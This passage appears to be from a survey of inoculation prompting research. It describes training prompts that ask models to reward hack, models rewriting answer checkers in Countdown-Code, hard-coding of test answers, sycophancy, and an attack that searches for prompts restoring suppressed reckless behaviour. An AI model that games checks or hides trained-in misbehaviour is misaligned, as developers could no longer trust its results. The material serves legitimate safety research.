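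A separate paper by Wichers and colleagues with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), turns this into a simple test that can be run before training. Prompts that draw out more of the bad behaviour at that stage leave less of it after training. Good prompts can be hard to find, though. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), the prompts often failed to draw out the harmful trait they named, possibly because the original model refused harmful requests. The researchers tried ten rephrasings before settling on asking the model to play a villainous adviser.

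In reinforcement learning, the instruction goes into the training prompt. In a typical example for coding tasks, from *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), the prompt describes ways to cheat the tests, such as exiting before they run or returning the expected outputs without solving the problem. It then includes the instruction "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity" and an explanation that this helps developers find flaws in the training tasks.

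*Countdown-Code* (2026) measured the effect of such an instruction on two Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The models had to combine given numbers to reach a target number, and a program checked their answers. They could also rewrite the checking function so that it accepted any answer, and the training prompt pointed out this loophole. The models used it in nearly 100% of attempts during training, but almost never after the researchers removed the sentence about it.

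This separation is striking, but if nearly every rewarded attempt is a hack, the model learns very little from the reward about solving the puzzle. GRPO scores each sample relative to the others in its group, so if all of them were equally successful hacks, they would get the same reward, and the reward would produce no update. Inoculation is more useful when the instruction permits hacking but many rewarded attempts still contain honest work.

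Inoculation is meant to confine the damage from over-optimisation to a prompt that users won't normally send. It does not reduce over-optimisation during training or correct the reward. The developer also has to know enough about the reward's flaw to describe it. A developer could inoculate against response C by prompting for long, confident answers even when they are wrong, but only if someone had already noticed that the reward model overrates them.

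*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses a related idea without asking for bad behaviour. During training, labels describe how the model's response will be evaluated, so that a developer can later specify a stricter evaluation than the one that provided the training signal. This is similar to requesting a higher return than the data contain, and it also depends on how the network generalises. The evidence so far is two deliberately small experiments.

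### A label that users cannot type

An inoculation prompt has the same weakness as SteerLM's toxicity setting, because any user can type it. Africa and Holmes (2026) tried to prevent this in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* by replacing the English instruction with a new token that they delete before release. They used supervised fine-tuning, so the experiment tests how well a label can contain bad behaviour, but not whether it would still do so under reinforcement learning.

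Africa and Holmes first train the model to associate the token with the unwanted trait, using about a thousand pairs of answers to the same request, one with the trait and one without. In one task, for example, the model has to identify which answer shows more of the trait the token stands for. This training changes only the token's two vectors, about 20 kilobytes in total. They then fine-tune the model on data that is half bad examples, each with the token as its entire system prompt, and half clean examples. Finally, they delete the token's vectors so that no text a user types can produce the token.

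They tested this on versions of Qwen, Gemma and OLMo with 27 to 32 billion parameters, using 5,000 training examples and three runs per condition. One task used programming solutions that hard-code the answers to the tests. The table gives the percentage of new problems on which each model hard-coded the answers, first with no request to do so and then when a user typed the English label or a close variant.

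| Training | Qwen, not asked | Qwen, asked | Gemma, not asked | Gemma, asked | OLMo, not asked | OLMo, asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | – | 31.5 | – | 96.9 | – | 40.1 |
| No inoculation | 96.3 | 96.1 | 98.5 | 97.5 | 87.1 | 93.6 |
| English label and clean examples | 4.9 | 75.6 | 5.3 | 80.1 | 5.7 | 80.9 |
| New token and clean examples | 4.4 | 29.7 | 5.4 | 73.7 | 5.6 | 10.4 |
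| Bad examples routed to deleted parameters | 0.0 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 4.7 | 5.0 |

Either label cut unrequested hard-coding from around 90% or more to about 5%. The clean examples probably account for part of this drop, since adding them to an English label also reduced unwanted behaviour in the extreme sports task. When asked to hard-code, models with the English label did so in three-quarters or more of their solutions, while with the new token Qwen returned to about its original rate and OLMo remained well below its own. Gemma's 73.7% is weak evidence about the method, because the original Gemma complied with nearly every such request.

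The last row shows a different approach, gradient routing, which stores what the model learns from the bad examples in extra parameters and then deletes them. It removed hard-coding most thoroughly but also damaged useful skills. With gradient routing, 50% of OLMo's programs and 32% of Gemma's were correct, against 56% and 63% with the new token. The Qwen version wrote almost no correct code, so its zeros are uninformative.

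On the sports task, the models learned from reckless advice that also contained some historical background, which Africa and Holmes wanted the models to keep including. After training with the English label, 32% of Qwen's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, for example hostile to people, when the label was in the prompt. With the new token, 0.1% were. But the new token also reduced the wanted behaviour on OLMo, which included historical background in 15 to 49% of its answers across the main tasks, compared with about 50% with the English label.

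The method failed on two other traits, sycophancy and harassment. Sycophancy here meant agreeing with wrong answers about greatest common divisors. Qwen did this 29.8% of the time without inoculation, 27.4% with the new token and 17.7% with the English label. On OLMo, the new token made sycophancy slightly worse. Inoculation also increased harassment in OLMo's persuasive replies, from a score of 8.8 out of 100 without inoculation to 19.7 with the new token and 20.3 with the English label.

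Even where the token worked, it hid the behaviour rather than removing it. Africa and Holmes tested an attack in which a program with access to the model's weights searched for a prompt that would restore the reckless advice. On Gemma, the search restored nearly as much as it did after training with the English label, and on OLMo about half as much. It failed on Qwen. They think an ordinary filter could catch the odd-looking prompts, but a filter does not protect a model that anyone can download, as with SteerLM's toxicity setting.

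It is uncertain how far these results carry over to reinforcement learning, where a model can discover hacks that no prompt has described. Africa and Holmes cite a 2026 study by Wong and colleagues in which inoculation gave only partial protection against reward hacking in that setting.

### Settings in released models

Anthropic has nevertheless used inoculation in training released models. Africa and Holmes report, citing the company's documents, that it used the method in high-risk parts of the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

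Users can also choose some settings themselves. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it gave developers a verbosity setting (low, medium or high) and a reasoning effort setting, which influences how much the model reasons before it answers. In gpt-oss, a pair of open models released the same month, the effort level is set by a line in the system prompt, such as "Reasoning: low". Higher levels make the reasoning longer on average, according to OpenAI's model card.

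These settings look like SteerLM's attribute values, but OpenAI has not published the training objective for either one. A verbosity setting could come from supervised examples labelled by length, or from reinforcement learning with a reward for brevity whose weight depends on the setting. Outsiders can measure how answer length and accuracy change with the setting, but they cannot count these models as evidence for conditioning by imitation or by reinforcement learning.
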